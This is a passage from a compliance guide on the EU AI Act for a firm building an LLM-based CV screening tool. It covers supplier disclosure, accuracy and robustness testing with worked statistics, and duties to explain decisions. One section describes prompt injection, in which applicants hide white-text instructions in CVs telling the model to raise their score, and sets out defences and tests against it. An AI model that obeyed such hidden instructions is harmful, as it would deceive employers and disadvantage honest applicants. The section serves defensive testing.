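*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which records whether a company discloses a particular fact about its main model, how it built that model or how people use it. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral.

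The average score was just under 41 out of 100.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average was 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues have since changed the indicators and added new companies, so the fall overstates how much more secretive suppliers have become. Part of the fall is real, because some companies stopped sharing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

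Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and the use and effects of their models after release. They published many evaluations, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test material overlapped with its training data. Such overlap inflates scores, so a builder should not put a supplier's benchmark result in its technical file as proof of accuracy.

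Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures public disclosure, so it does not cover what suppliers tell customers in confidence. Its scores also partly reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. It covers models that their makers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The index is still useful for choosing a supplier. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosures about how they built their models. Signatories of the Code of Practice did only slightly better than other companies. Open weights are little guarantee of transparency, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish theirs and averaged 30.

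### When the supplier refuses

If a supplier withholds the documentation that Article 53 requires, the builder can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July and takes complaints on a form sent by email. The builder has to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint and, where possible, attach evidence. A dated request with the supplier's reply, or proof that no reply came within 14 days, would be useful evidence. The Commission treats complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones, which may deter a firm whose only product depends on the supplier.

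The channel covers only Articles 53 to 55. A supplier that refuses a written agreement breaches Article 25, and member states set the penalties for that breach, so the builder would presumably have to complain to a national market surveillance authority. A complaint there would have no effect before December 2027. Even then, fining the supplier would not provide the information missing from the builder's file. An agreement that gives the builder a remedy if the supplier fails to answer, such as a right to end the contract early, may be more useful than a complaint.

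By early December 2026, there was no public sign of official guidelines or model contract terms for these agreements. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, and the Commission's list of planned guidance, reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes a set on responsibilities along the AI value chain. Article 25(4) allows but does not require the AI Office to publish free, voluntary model contract terms. A firm negotiating now has to draft its own clauses and should include a right to renegotiate them once the official versions appear.

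If the supplier won't answer, the builder has to get the information itself or narrow what it claims for the tool. If it can't learn which languages the model handles well, it can test the tool on CVs in German, French and Portuguese and sell it only for those languages. If it can't get notice of changes to the model, it can rerun a fixed set of CVs every day and check whether the scores change. If it can neither get the information nor narrow its claims for a risk that matters, it needs another supplier.

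A reviewer should be able to follow all of this in the technical file. It should contain the standard documentation for the exact version in use, the written agreement, and the builder's dated request and the reply. Without a record of the request, a reviewer might conclude that the builder never asked. For each item the supplier refused, the file should name the test or restriction the builder used instead.

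## Setting accuracy and robustness levels and testing against them

The builder must decide how accurate and robust its system needs to be, and then show that it meets those levels. Article 15 of the AI Act governs both tasks but sets no numerical thresholds.

### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. According to CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), the Commission told the standards bodies to understand accuracy as the system's ability to perform its task, which is broader than the share of right answers. Speed could therefore count towards accuracy in a connected car, where a delay can cause injury, but it hardly matters in a tool that scores CVs.

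The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle", as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out. A builder whose model can change needs its own working definition. One option is a minimum result on a fixed set of test cases, which the tool must reach on any day and with any version of the model.

Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) said it was unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. Paragraph 3 requires the builder to declare its accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the builder has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them.

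Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which sounds stricter than the "appropriate" level in paragraph 1. A more workable reading is that paragraph 1 sets the level and paragraph 4 requires the builder to take all measures reasonably open to it, since a literal reading would require a twelve-person firm to buy every improvement on the market. Under the more workable reading, a firm could meet its target and still be in breach because it left out a simple fix, such as checking for empty files before scoring.

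The same paragraph covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after release uses its own biased outputs as input. The CV tool does not learn after release, so the rule does not apply to it directly. But if the firm added each employer's past shortlists to the supporting data, the tool would judge new applicants partly by its own earlier choices, and the firm should treat that as the same risk.

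Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* places accidents under robustness (paragraph 4) and deliberate manipulation under cybersecurity (paragraph 5). A CV whose two columns come out scrambled therefore falls under paragraph 4, and one with a message to the model in white text falls under paragraph 5. Paragraph 5 also lists attacks on training data and pre-trained components, where the builder depends on what the supplier discloses.

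The 2026 amendments, in the EUR-Lex text, simplify cybersecurity compliance for systems covered by the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), which sets security rules for products with digital elements. A system that meets that regulation's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77*, the risk assessment must then consider attacks specific to AI and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Software that employers install is more likely to qualify than a service they reach only through a browser. The builder must still show accuracy and robustness separately.

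### Who decides what is appropriate

Under self-assessment, the builder first decides what levels of accuracy and robustness are appropriate, though a market surveillance authority can later disagree and a court can overrule both. The European Commission's *Recital 74* gives two criteria, the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that makes these criteria more precise. They expect the European standard now in draft to prescribe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers.

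CERRE proposes that a system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as a better non-AI method if one is in common use. The accuracy of other AI systems would count as state of the art only once it has been normal for a reasonable time, so one outstanding new product would not make its competitors unlawful. A less accurate system could still be acceptable if its provider proves that it brings an important benefit to society. The proposal has no legal force, but a small firm can use it to justify its accuracy target in a way that an authority can check.

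Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show why average human accuracy cannot set the required level in every case. They describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while other people see a general practitioner first. A system that replaces the dermatologists should perform better than they do, but a less accurate one may be good enough to support the general practitioners. The CV tool is closer to a replacement. Recruiters make the final choice, but they will rarely read the CVs below the threshold, so the tool alone will assess most applicants.

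### Choosing a metric

Suppose the firm tests its tool on 1,000 past applications. A panel of recruiters has already agreed which applicants belong on the shortlist.

| | Panel would shortlist | Panel would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool shortlists | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Tool rejects | 70 | 690 | 760 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The tool matches the panel on 180 + 690 = 870 decisions, so its accuracy is 87%. A tool that rejected everybody would score 75%, which makes 87% less impressive than it looks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a more extreme example, an app said to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. Skin cancer is so rare in the general population that an app that never detected it could score about as well.

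Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of suitable applicants that the tool finds, here 180 of 250, or 72%. Precision is the share of applicants on the tool's shortlist who are suitable, here 180 of 240, or 75%. Recall matters most to applicants, because the tool leaves out 70 people whom the panel would have shortlisted. A recruiter can easily remove an unsuitable applicant from the shortlist but will probably never notice that a suitable one is missing.

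Lowering the shortlist threshold from 70 to 65 would raise recall at the expense of accuracy. Suppose the tool then misses 55 suitable applicants and wrongly shortlists 120. Recall rises to 78% and accuracy falls to 82.5%. To compare the two settings, the firm has to decide how many wrong shortlistings are as bad as one missed applicant. Call that number *w*:

- cost at a threshold of 70 = 70*w* + 60
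- cost at a threshold of 65 = 55*w* + 120

The two settings are equally harmful when *w* = 4. If missing a suitable applicant is more than four times as bad as shortlisting an unsuitable one, 65 is the better setting, although it is less accurate. Testing cannot determine *w*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using such a weight assumes the two harms are comparable, which people may dispute. If the firm keeps 70 as its default, it should record the weight it chose and its reasons.

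Annex IV requires the technical file to justify the metrics. The firm should report accuracy, recall and precision separately, because a score that combines precision and recall, such as F1, hides which kind of error the tool makes.

### Setting the minimum

Article 9 requires the firm to set its metrics and minimum levels before the test. Otherwise, the firm could wait for the results and then call whatever levels the system reached appropriate.

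To apply CERRE's rule, the firm asks recruiters outside the panel to judge the same applications at their normal speed. Suppose that on average they match the panel on 84% of decisions and find 70% of the suitable applicants. The firm could then require the tool to do at least as well on both measures, and to give the same decision for at least 90% of CVs after harmless changes in wording. It must also specify whether each minimum applies to the measured result or to the lower end of its margin of error. The second, stricter rule is easier to defend but requires more test cases.

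This comparison has a weakness, because people also set the right answers. If the panel undervalues applicants with career breaks, a tool that does the same will score as accurate. Nobody can observe how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so the 87% measures agreement with experienced recruiters. Where accuracy is hard to measure, CERRE suggests testing whether the system is accurate enough to avoid causing risks to the people concerned or to any subgroup of them. The firm can partly address the weakness by testing for bias without relying on the panel's answers.

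### What Article 10 requires of the test data

If the firm counts as not having trained any model, only its test data must meet the quality criteria. The summary above the text of the European Commission's *Article 10* suggests that all datasets must meet them, but the summary is not binding, and paragraph 6 of the article prevails.

The test data must be as complete as possible and reflect the places and circumstances in which employers will use the tool. The firm must also document where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, how the firm labelled the data, what it assumes the data measures, and which gaps remain. Past applications were collected to fill a particular job, so the firm needs a basis in data protection law for using them again.

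A reasonable way to build the reference set is as follows:

1. Draw applications from many vacancies and employers, covering every type of job and language for which the firm will sell the tool.
2. Have at least three recruiters judge each application independently, without seeing the tool's score.
3. Record how often they agree, then let them discuss the rest and settle on an answer.
4. Keep the difficult cases. Removing applications on which the panel disagreed would make the tool look better than it is.
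5. Lock the set away from the people who write the prompt.

Even though nobody trains a model, the firm needs to choose the prompt and the threshold on a separate set of applications from the one it uses for testing. If it tries twenty prompts on the same 1,000 applications and keeps the best, it has fitted the prompt to those applications and will overestimate how well the prompt works on new ones. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters, so example CVs pasted into a prompt do not seem to count, but they can still bias the scores.

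### How precise the result is

Another 1,000 applications would give a slightly different result. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.87 and *n* = 1,000, the margin is 2.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 84.9% to 89.1%, which is above the recruiters' 84%. Recall is estimated from only the 250 suitable applicants, so its interval is wider, from 66% to 78%. The firm can therefore say that the tool found 72% of the suitable applicants, but it has not shown that the tool finds more than recruiters do.

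The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a misleading job description can spoil the scores of everyone who applied for that job. With *m* applications per vacancy and a correlation *r* between their errors, the margin grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.02, the margin is 2.3 points with ten applications from each of 100 vacancies and 2.9 points with fifty from each of 20, so it is better to take a few applications from many vacancies. The firm can also estimate the interval by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples of the test set. It should resample whole vacancies rather than single applications.

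The technical file must also give the tool's accuracy for the groups on whom employers will use it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants are over 50. If the tool were 87% accurate for them too, the margin of error would be 4.7 points, about 2.2 (√5) times as wide as for all 1,000, because the group is one fifth the size. Suppose instead that the tool matches the panel on 166 of these 200 decisions (83%) and on 704 of the other 800 (88%).

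| Group | Matches | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 166 of 200 | 83% | 78% to 88% |
| 50 or younger | 704 of 800 | 88% | 86% to 90% |

The difference is 5 points, with a margin of 5.7. The tool may treat both groups equally well, or it may be more than 10 points worse for older applicants, so the firm cannot report this as evidence of equal treatment. It should collect more applications from people over 50. It would need about 1,100 to bring the margin for that group down to 2 points at 87% accuracy. Combinations of characteristics are harder to test because fewer applicants share them. If 90 of the applicants are women over 50, the margin for them is about 7 points. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set balanced by sex and by ethnicity can still represent a combination of the two badly, so that discrimination against people with that combination goes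 unnoticed.

Another test needs fewer people. The firm changes only the name or date of birth on a CV and compares the new score with the original. Any consistent difference comes from that detail, and the result does not depend on the panel's opinion. But the test misses subtler signals, such as a gap for parental leave or the name of a school.

Testing for bias by ethnic origin, religion or disability can require sensitive personal data. The new Article 4a allows their use exceptionally, where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The firm should therefore try altered CVs first and keep the results, which may show why they were not enough. Article 4a also forbids transmitting the sensitive data to other parties, which makes testing difficult for a tool that sends every CV to a supplier's servers. The firm can keep a table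 of applicants' ethnic origin on its own computers and match it to the scores afterwards. But a CV may reveal a disability or a religion, and Article 4a gives no method for running a bias test on such a CV with a hosted model.

### Testing robustness

To test robustness, the firm changes the input in a known way and compares the result with the one it expects. The panel does not need to make any new judgements for this.

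| Test | What the firm changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Same decision |
| Rewriting | Wording and style, with the same qualifications | Same decision |
| Reformatting | Order of sections, a table in place of a list, two columns, a scanned copy | Same decision |
| Other languages | Language of the CV, using a professional translation | Same decision in every language the firm supports |
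| Personal details | Name or date of birth | Same decision |
| Missing data | A page, some dates or an entry in the diploma table | A warning or no score, if the missing part matters |
| Changed qualifications | Removal of a licence the job requires | A lower score |
| Hidden instructions | Text in the CV addressed to the model | Same decision as without it |

The changed-qualifications test is needed because a tool that rejected everyone would pass a test of stability alone. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) measured both how well models recognised stronger candidates and how stable their decisions were. They built candidate profiles at set levels of competence, so they knew which candidates were stronger, and turned each profile into several differently presented CVs. Before scoring, an automatic check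 removed any version that changed the underlying evidence. Across six set-ups with open models, they found that recognising stronger candidates did not ensure stable decisions. Using the chat format for which a model was trained helped several models recognise stronger candidates but did not remove the instability.

The result shows that a builder cannot infer stability from a good accuracy score. It comes from open models, so it does not indicate how unstable a particular hosted model is.

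The check of rewritten CVs before scoring is worth copying, because a language model may turn "assisted with budgets" into "managed budgets", and then the score ought to change. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) used a prompt that forbade adding or removing qualifications. It also kept the number of jobs the same and the length within 10% of the original. Such instructions reduce the problem, but someone should still compare at least a sample of the rewrites with the originals. The study also tested three versions of the evaluation prompt, which were a baseline, one rephrased by a person and one rephrased by a language model. A builder can do the same to find out whether its results depend on the prompt's wording.

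Suppose the firm rewrites each of its 1,000 CVs in five ways. For 940 of them, the tool gives the same decision on the original and all five rewrites, so 94% are stable, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92.5% to 95.5%. The result exceeds the 90% minimum, but for the other 60 applicants, the decision would depend on how they worded their CVs.

This figure depends on the number of rewrites, because each one is another chance for the decision to change. Across 5,000 rewrites, the 60 unstable CVs account for 60 to 300 changed decisions, so between 1.2% and 6% of rewrites change the decision. The firm should report both this rate and the 94%.

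The firm also has to separate the effect of wording from chance. A hosted model can return different scores for identical requests, even with its randomness setting at zero. The firm therefore runs each unchanged CV six times, the same number as in the rewriting test. If the decision changes for 20 CVs without any rewriting, roughly 20 of the 60 unstable cases are due to chance and the other 40 to wording. The two problems need different remedies, because averaging several runs reduces random variation but does little about a consistent bias toward polished prose.

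Many unstable CVs will have scores close to 70, where a two-point change can reverse the decision. The tool could mark these applicants as borderline. CERRE recommends telling users how uncertain each output is, since a particular output can be very uncertain even when the system's average accuracy is high. The spread of a CV's scores over several runs is a usable measure of this uncertainty, although a model can also give the same wrong score every time.

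Some tests depend on a tool's design. The CV tool scores one CV per request, so the order of the applicants cannot affect it. Tools that compare candidates side by side need a test for order effects. The pairwise prompt in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* includes an instruction not to favour the first candidate merely for appearing first. A builder that uses such an instruction should check whether it works by swapping the candidates.

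Translation tests can show whether language alone changes a CV's score, but a translated German CV keeps its German structure and diplomas. The firm therefore also needs to test real CVs from each country where it sells the tool.

### Instructions hidden in CVs

A language model receives the builder's prompt and the applicant's CV as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions in either. An applicant can exploit this by adding a sentence in white or tiny type that a recruiter will not see, telling the model to give a high score. This is called prompt injection. The applicant has permission to submit a CV but not to instruct the tool, so the attack falls under Article 15(5).

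*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) tested such attacks on a model that ranked ten CVs for an IT job, with instructions hidden in one CV or in several at once. The ranking prompt included an instruction to consider only the job posting and the text of each CV. That restriction offers little protection in principle, because the hidden instruction is part of the CV's text.

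When a model ranks ten CVs in one request, an instruction in one of them can directly affect the other nine applicants. The CV tool's separate requests prevent that, but an applicant can still raise their own score. The firm can reduce the risk further in several ways:

- Mark the CV clearly as material to assess, and keep it apart from the instructions.
- Compare the text in the file with the text visible on the page, and flag any difference.
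- Allow the model to return only a score and reasons, with no access to other files or tools.
- Send suspicious CVs to a person.

None of these is complete. The firm should not automatically reject flagged applicants, because hidden text may come from a template or from software that makes documents readable for blind people.

To test its defences, the firm can add hidden instructions to 100 CVs that the tool has rejected and count how many then pass the threshold. If none do, the earlier formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. The true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate 100 attempts would have a 5% chance of producing no successes. This limit applies only to the kinds of instruction tested, and attackers will try others, so the firm needs to add new examples as they become known. It should also run the defences on ordinary CVs to find out how many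 honest applicants they flag.

### Backup models and other fallbacks

Under Article 15, firms can achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. Recital 75 of the AI Act describes mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when something abnormal happens. The CV tool needs such a mechanism for unreadable files. If a scanned CV yields twelve words of text, the tool should give no score, because a 0 would look like a judgement of the applicant, and it should ask a recruiter to read the original.

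The firm could try to catch wrong scores by having a second language model score each CV and sending disagreements to a recruiter. This helps less the more often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 130 of the 1,000 applications.

| | If errors are independent | If 80 errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Applications on which the models disagree | About 226 | 100 |
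| First model's errors that the comparison catches | About 113 | 50 |
| First model's errors that it misses | About 17 | 80 |

The two models will probably make some of the same errors, because suppliers train their models on similar material and both models in this tool would receive the same prompt, extracted text and diploma table. If a diploma is missing from the table, both may mark its holders down. The firm can count the shared errors on its reference set before it relies on the second model. Safeguards that work differently, such as a simple rule that looks for required licences or a recruiter who reads a random sample of rejected CVs, may catch more of these errors.

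If the firm uses a backup during outages and it matches the panel on only 80% of decisions, the declared 87% is wrong whenever the backup is running. The firm must test the backup as thoroughly as the main model, or pause the tool until the main model returns. A backup from the same supplier may fail in the same outage.

### Why public benchmarks are not enough

A builder cannot rely on the supplier's benchmark scores alone, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain. Most machine-learning evaluation compares models with one another, but a high-risk use requires evidence about the whole system in its setting. The CV tool may fail to read a two-column Portuguese CV even if its underlying model scores highly in mathematics. Even a public benchmark for CV screening would use someone else's prompt, threshold and job descriptions.

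Benchmarks are still useful for choosing which models to test, and a poor result in Portuguese is a good reason to drop a model early. If the firm's 1,000 applications all came from office jobs, its 87% figure is weak evidence of how the tool performs for nurses or warehouse workers. Large employers may want to repeat the test on their own past applications, and the firm can help by supplying the procedure with the tool.

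### What the firm may declare

The instructions for use should state what the firm measured, on whom, and how precise the measurements are. Recital 74 encourages providers to make this information easy to understand and free of misleading statements.

| Possible statement | Can the firm make it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The tool matched a recruiter panel on 87% of 1,000 applications (95% interval: 85% to 89%)." | Yes | It gives the metric, the comparison and the precision |
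| "It found 72% of the applicants the panel would have shortlisted (66% to 78%)." | Yes | Employers need to know how many suitable people it misses |
| "For 94% of CVs, the decision stayed the same across five rewrites." | Yes | It names the test |
| "The tool is 94% robust." | No | Rewriting is only one kind of variation |
| "It picks the right candidate 87% of the time." | No | The panel's opinion is not a measure of job performance |
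| "It is equally accurate for applicants over 50." | No | The test could not rule out a large difference |

The declaration should also name the shortlist threshold, the model version, and the languages and job types tested. If an employer moves the threshold, the declared figures no longer apply. The firm can publish results for several thresholds or limit how far employers may move the threshold.

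To check these claims, a reviewer can first confirm that the document setting the minimum levels is older than the test results. The file should contain the decision for every application and every altered version, including failures, so that the reviewer can recalculate the totals. The reviewer can also rerun 100 randomly chosen applications on the same pinned version. If far fewer than 87 match the panel, either the firm made a mistake or the system has changed since the test.

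## What must be explained, and to whom

If the CV tool scores an applicant below the threshold, the applicant may ask the employer why. The employer has to answer, but it knows only what the builder has told it about the tool. Three duties in EU law affect that answer, two in the AI Act and one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

| | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
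|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | Builder | Deployer, here the employer | Controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data), normally the employer |
| To whom | Deployer | Affected person | The person whose data it is |
| When | Before the deployer uses a high-risk system | On request, after an adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system | On request, if the decision was solely automated |
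| What | How to interpret the output and use it appropriately | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| Exceptions | None for high-risk systems, but some items apply only "where applicable" | Critical infrastructure, limits in EU or national law, and cases that other EU law already covers | Limits in EU or national law, and the rights of others |
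| Applies to a hiring tool from | 2 December 2027 | Disputed | 25 May 2018 |

Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III. It does not apply to a medical device that is high-risk solely because of product law, although the GDPR may still entitle a patient to an explanation.

### What the builder owes the employer

Article 13, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires the instructions for use to help deployers interpret the system's output and, where applicable, to describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining that output. For example, a recruiter who sees a score of 64 needs to know that it does not mean the candidate has a 64% chance of doing the job well, and that another run might return 66.

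It is less clear whether Article 13 obliges the builder to supply everything the employer needs for an answer under Article 86. Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a builder could argue that helping with individual explanations is optional. Recital 72 supports the opposite reading because it links transparency to deployers' obligations under the Act as a whole. An employer would be safer specifying the help it needs in its contract with the builder.

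### When a score counts as a decision

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Under two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), this rule can apply to employers even when a recruiter is involved.

The first is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score and asked for the logic behind it. Although the lender, not SCHUFA, had refused the credit, the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

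The ruling rested on two arguments, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). First, the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the score in practice determined the outcome. Second, if the score were not a decision, people would lose the GDPR's protections for automated decisions, including the right to meaningful information.

Neither this case nor the later one concerned hiring, but recital 71 of the GDPR gives e-recruiting without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. Suppose an applicant scores 64, the threshold is 70, and recruiters open only the CVs on the shortlist. The score then determines the outcome at least as firmly as SCHUFA's did. The GDPR forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, which is a larger problem for the employer than having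 to explain them. If the employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant can also demand that a person review the case.

The ruling also matters to builders because, as the lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, it puts the duties on the agency that produces the score as well as on the lender. But SCHUFA ran its own database for its own business, whereas the CV firm scores the files that each employer uploads. If the firm acts only on the employer's instructions, the employer is the controller and has to answer the applicant. The firm has a weaker case for leaving that duty to the employer if it also uses the CVs for its own purposes, such as improving the prompt it sells to all its customers.

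### What a firm must explain, and what it may keep secret

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused it to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed the rest was a trade secret. The information it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, contradicting the result it had sent to the operator.

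An Austrian court wanted to know how much the agency had to reveal. Its expert had recommended disclosing the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had given under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check this information.

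The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must allow her to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets that standard. A firm can therefore fail by disclosing too little or by disclosing too much in an unusable form.

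Two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the credit industry that it would apply the ruling immediately. It said a general description of the method would probably not be enough, because the answer has to address the individual case. It also pointed to the Court's suggestion of telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

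A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant gets. The Court of Justice also found an Austrian provision incompatible with EU law because it generally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, warns that it can fine firms that do not provide the information or do not cooperate.

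This procedure assumes that the firm holds the secret. An employer using the CV tool has neither the prompt nor the model's weights, and the builder does not have the weights either. The builder can supply the prompt, the diploma table, the threshold and the stored requests and replies, and its contract should require this within days. An authority that wanted more would have to ask the model supplier. The weights probably would not help, since an applicant would find billions of numbers even harder to understand than the formula that the Court rejected.

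### What Article 86 adds

The European Parliament added Article 86 late in the negotiations, and the Commission's original proposal had no equivalent. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call it the only true individual right in the Act. They concede that SCHUFA, decided while the Act was still being negotiated, removed much of the need for it. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence for solely automated decisions.

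Article 86 mainly covers the remaining decisions, those in which a person took a real part. Suppose another applicant scores 72, and a recruiter reads the CV alongside the tool's reasons and rejects the applicant. Whether this decision was taken "on the basis of" the tool's output depends on how much influence the phrase requires. Recital 171 of the Act refers to decisions based mainly on the output, which might exclude this applicant. Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the result, because they argue that the article would otherwise add nothing to the GDPR. Wendehorst had campaigned for such a right in an earlier opinion, so she is not neutral, but the argument is sound. An employer that explains both kinds of rejection doesn't have to decide how much the score influenced each recruiter.

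They also prevent an employer from avoiding the duty by claiming that it used a high-risk tool only for preparatory work. But Article 86 does not apply if the builder has validly classified the tool as exempt under Article 6(3).

People can use the right only if they know about the system. Article 26(11) therefore requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty covers more people than Article 86, because the decision need not be adverse or have serious effects.

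### Whether Article 86 already applies

The 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendments did not postpone apply from that date, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) advises firms to check each duty separately because there was no blanket postponement. Neither discusses Article 86, but on this approach the right it grants has existed since August. A firm can tell whether a system is "listed in Annex III" by reading the annex. The legislators' reasons for the delay, such as missing technical standards, also have little to do with explaining a decision to an applicant.

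The opposing reading starts from the words "high-risk AI system". Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk and which are exempt, and it does not apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027. On this reading, no system has that legal status before then, so the right cannot apply. Articles 13 and 26(11) start on the same day, so an earlier right would oblige employers to explain tools before builders had to help them and before applicants had to be told. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, likewise describes the rules for Annex III systems as starting in December 2027 in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, though it does not single out Article 86.

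The dispute probably has little practical effect for now because of the exemption for systems already on the market. Article 111(2) grants the exemption to "operators", a term that includes deployers. Every hiring tool in use today was on the market before 2 December 2027, so its deployers appear to be exempt even if Article 86 already formally applies. A court could still read the exemption more narrowly, since recital 39 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describes it chiefly as giving providers more time.

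The exemption may also continue past the date because, under the same recital, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. If the firm launches the CV tool in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design, an employer that first buys it in 2028 might owe no explanation under Article 86. Rejected applicants would keep their GDPR rights, so an employer still needs a way to explain automated rejections.

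### The American rule on refusing credit

The United States has long had a more concrete duty to explain credit refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The duty applies whether a person, a simple scorecard or a language model assessed the application.

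Under Regulation B, a lender may not say merely that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors that the lender actually considered, and suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" can be enough, whereas an explanation under the GDPR would have to show how the firm had used that information.

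The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the position in Circular 2022-03 that a lender cannot avoid giving specific reasons by saying that its model is too opaque to yield them. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm the circular's status before citing it. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies regardless of the circular's status. A builder of lending tools who sells in both markets must be able to identify the factors behind each refusal.

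### Whether the Act requires an interpretable model

A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output, as with a short list of weighted criteria. Nobody can follow a large language model in this way. If Article 13 required an interpretable model, the CV tool would be unlawful however well the firm documented it.

Article 13 requires the system to be designed so that its *operation* is sufficiently transparent, which suggests that a good manual cannot make up for an opaque system. Recital 72 adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works.

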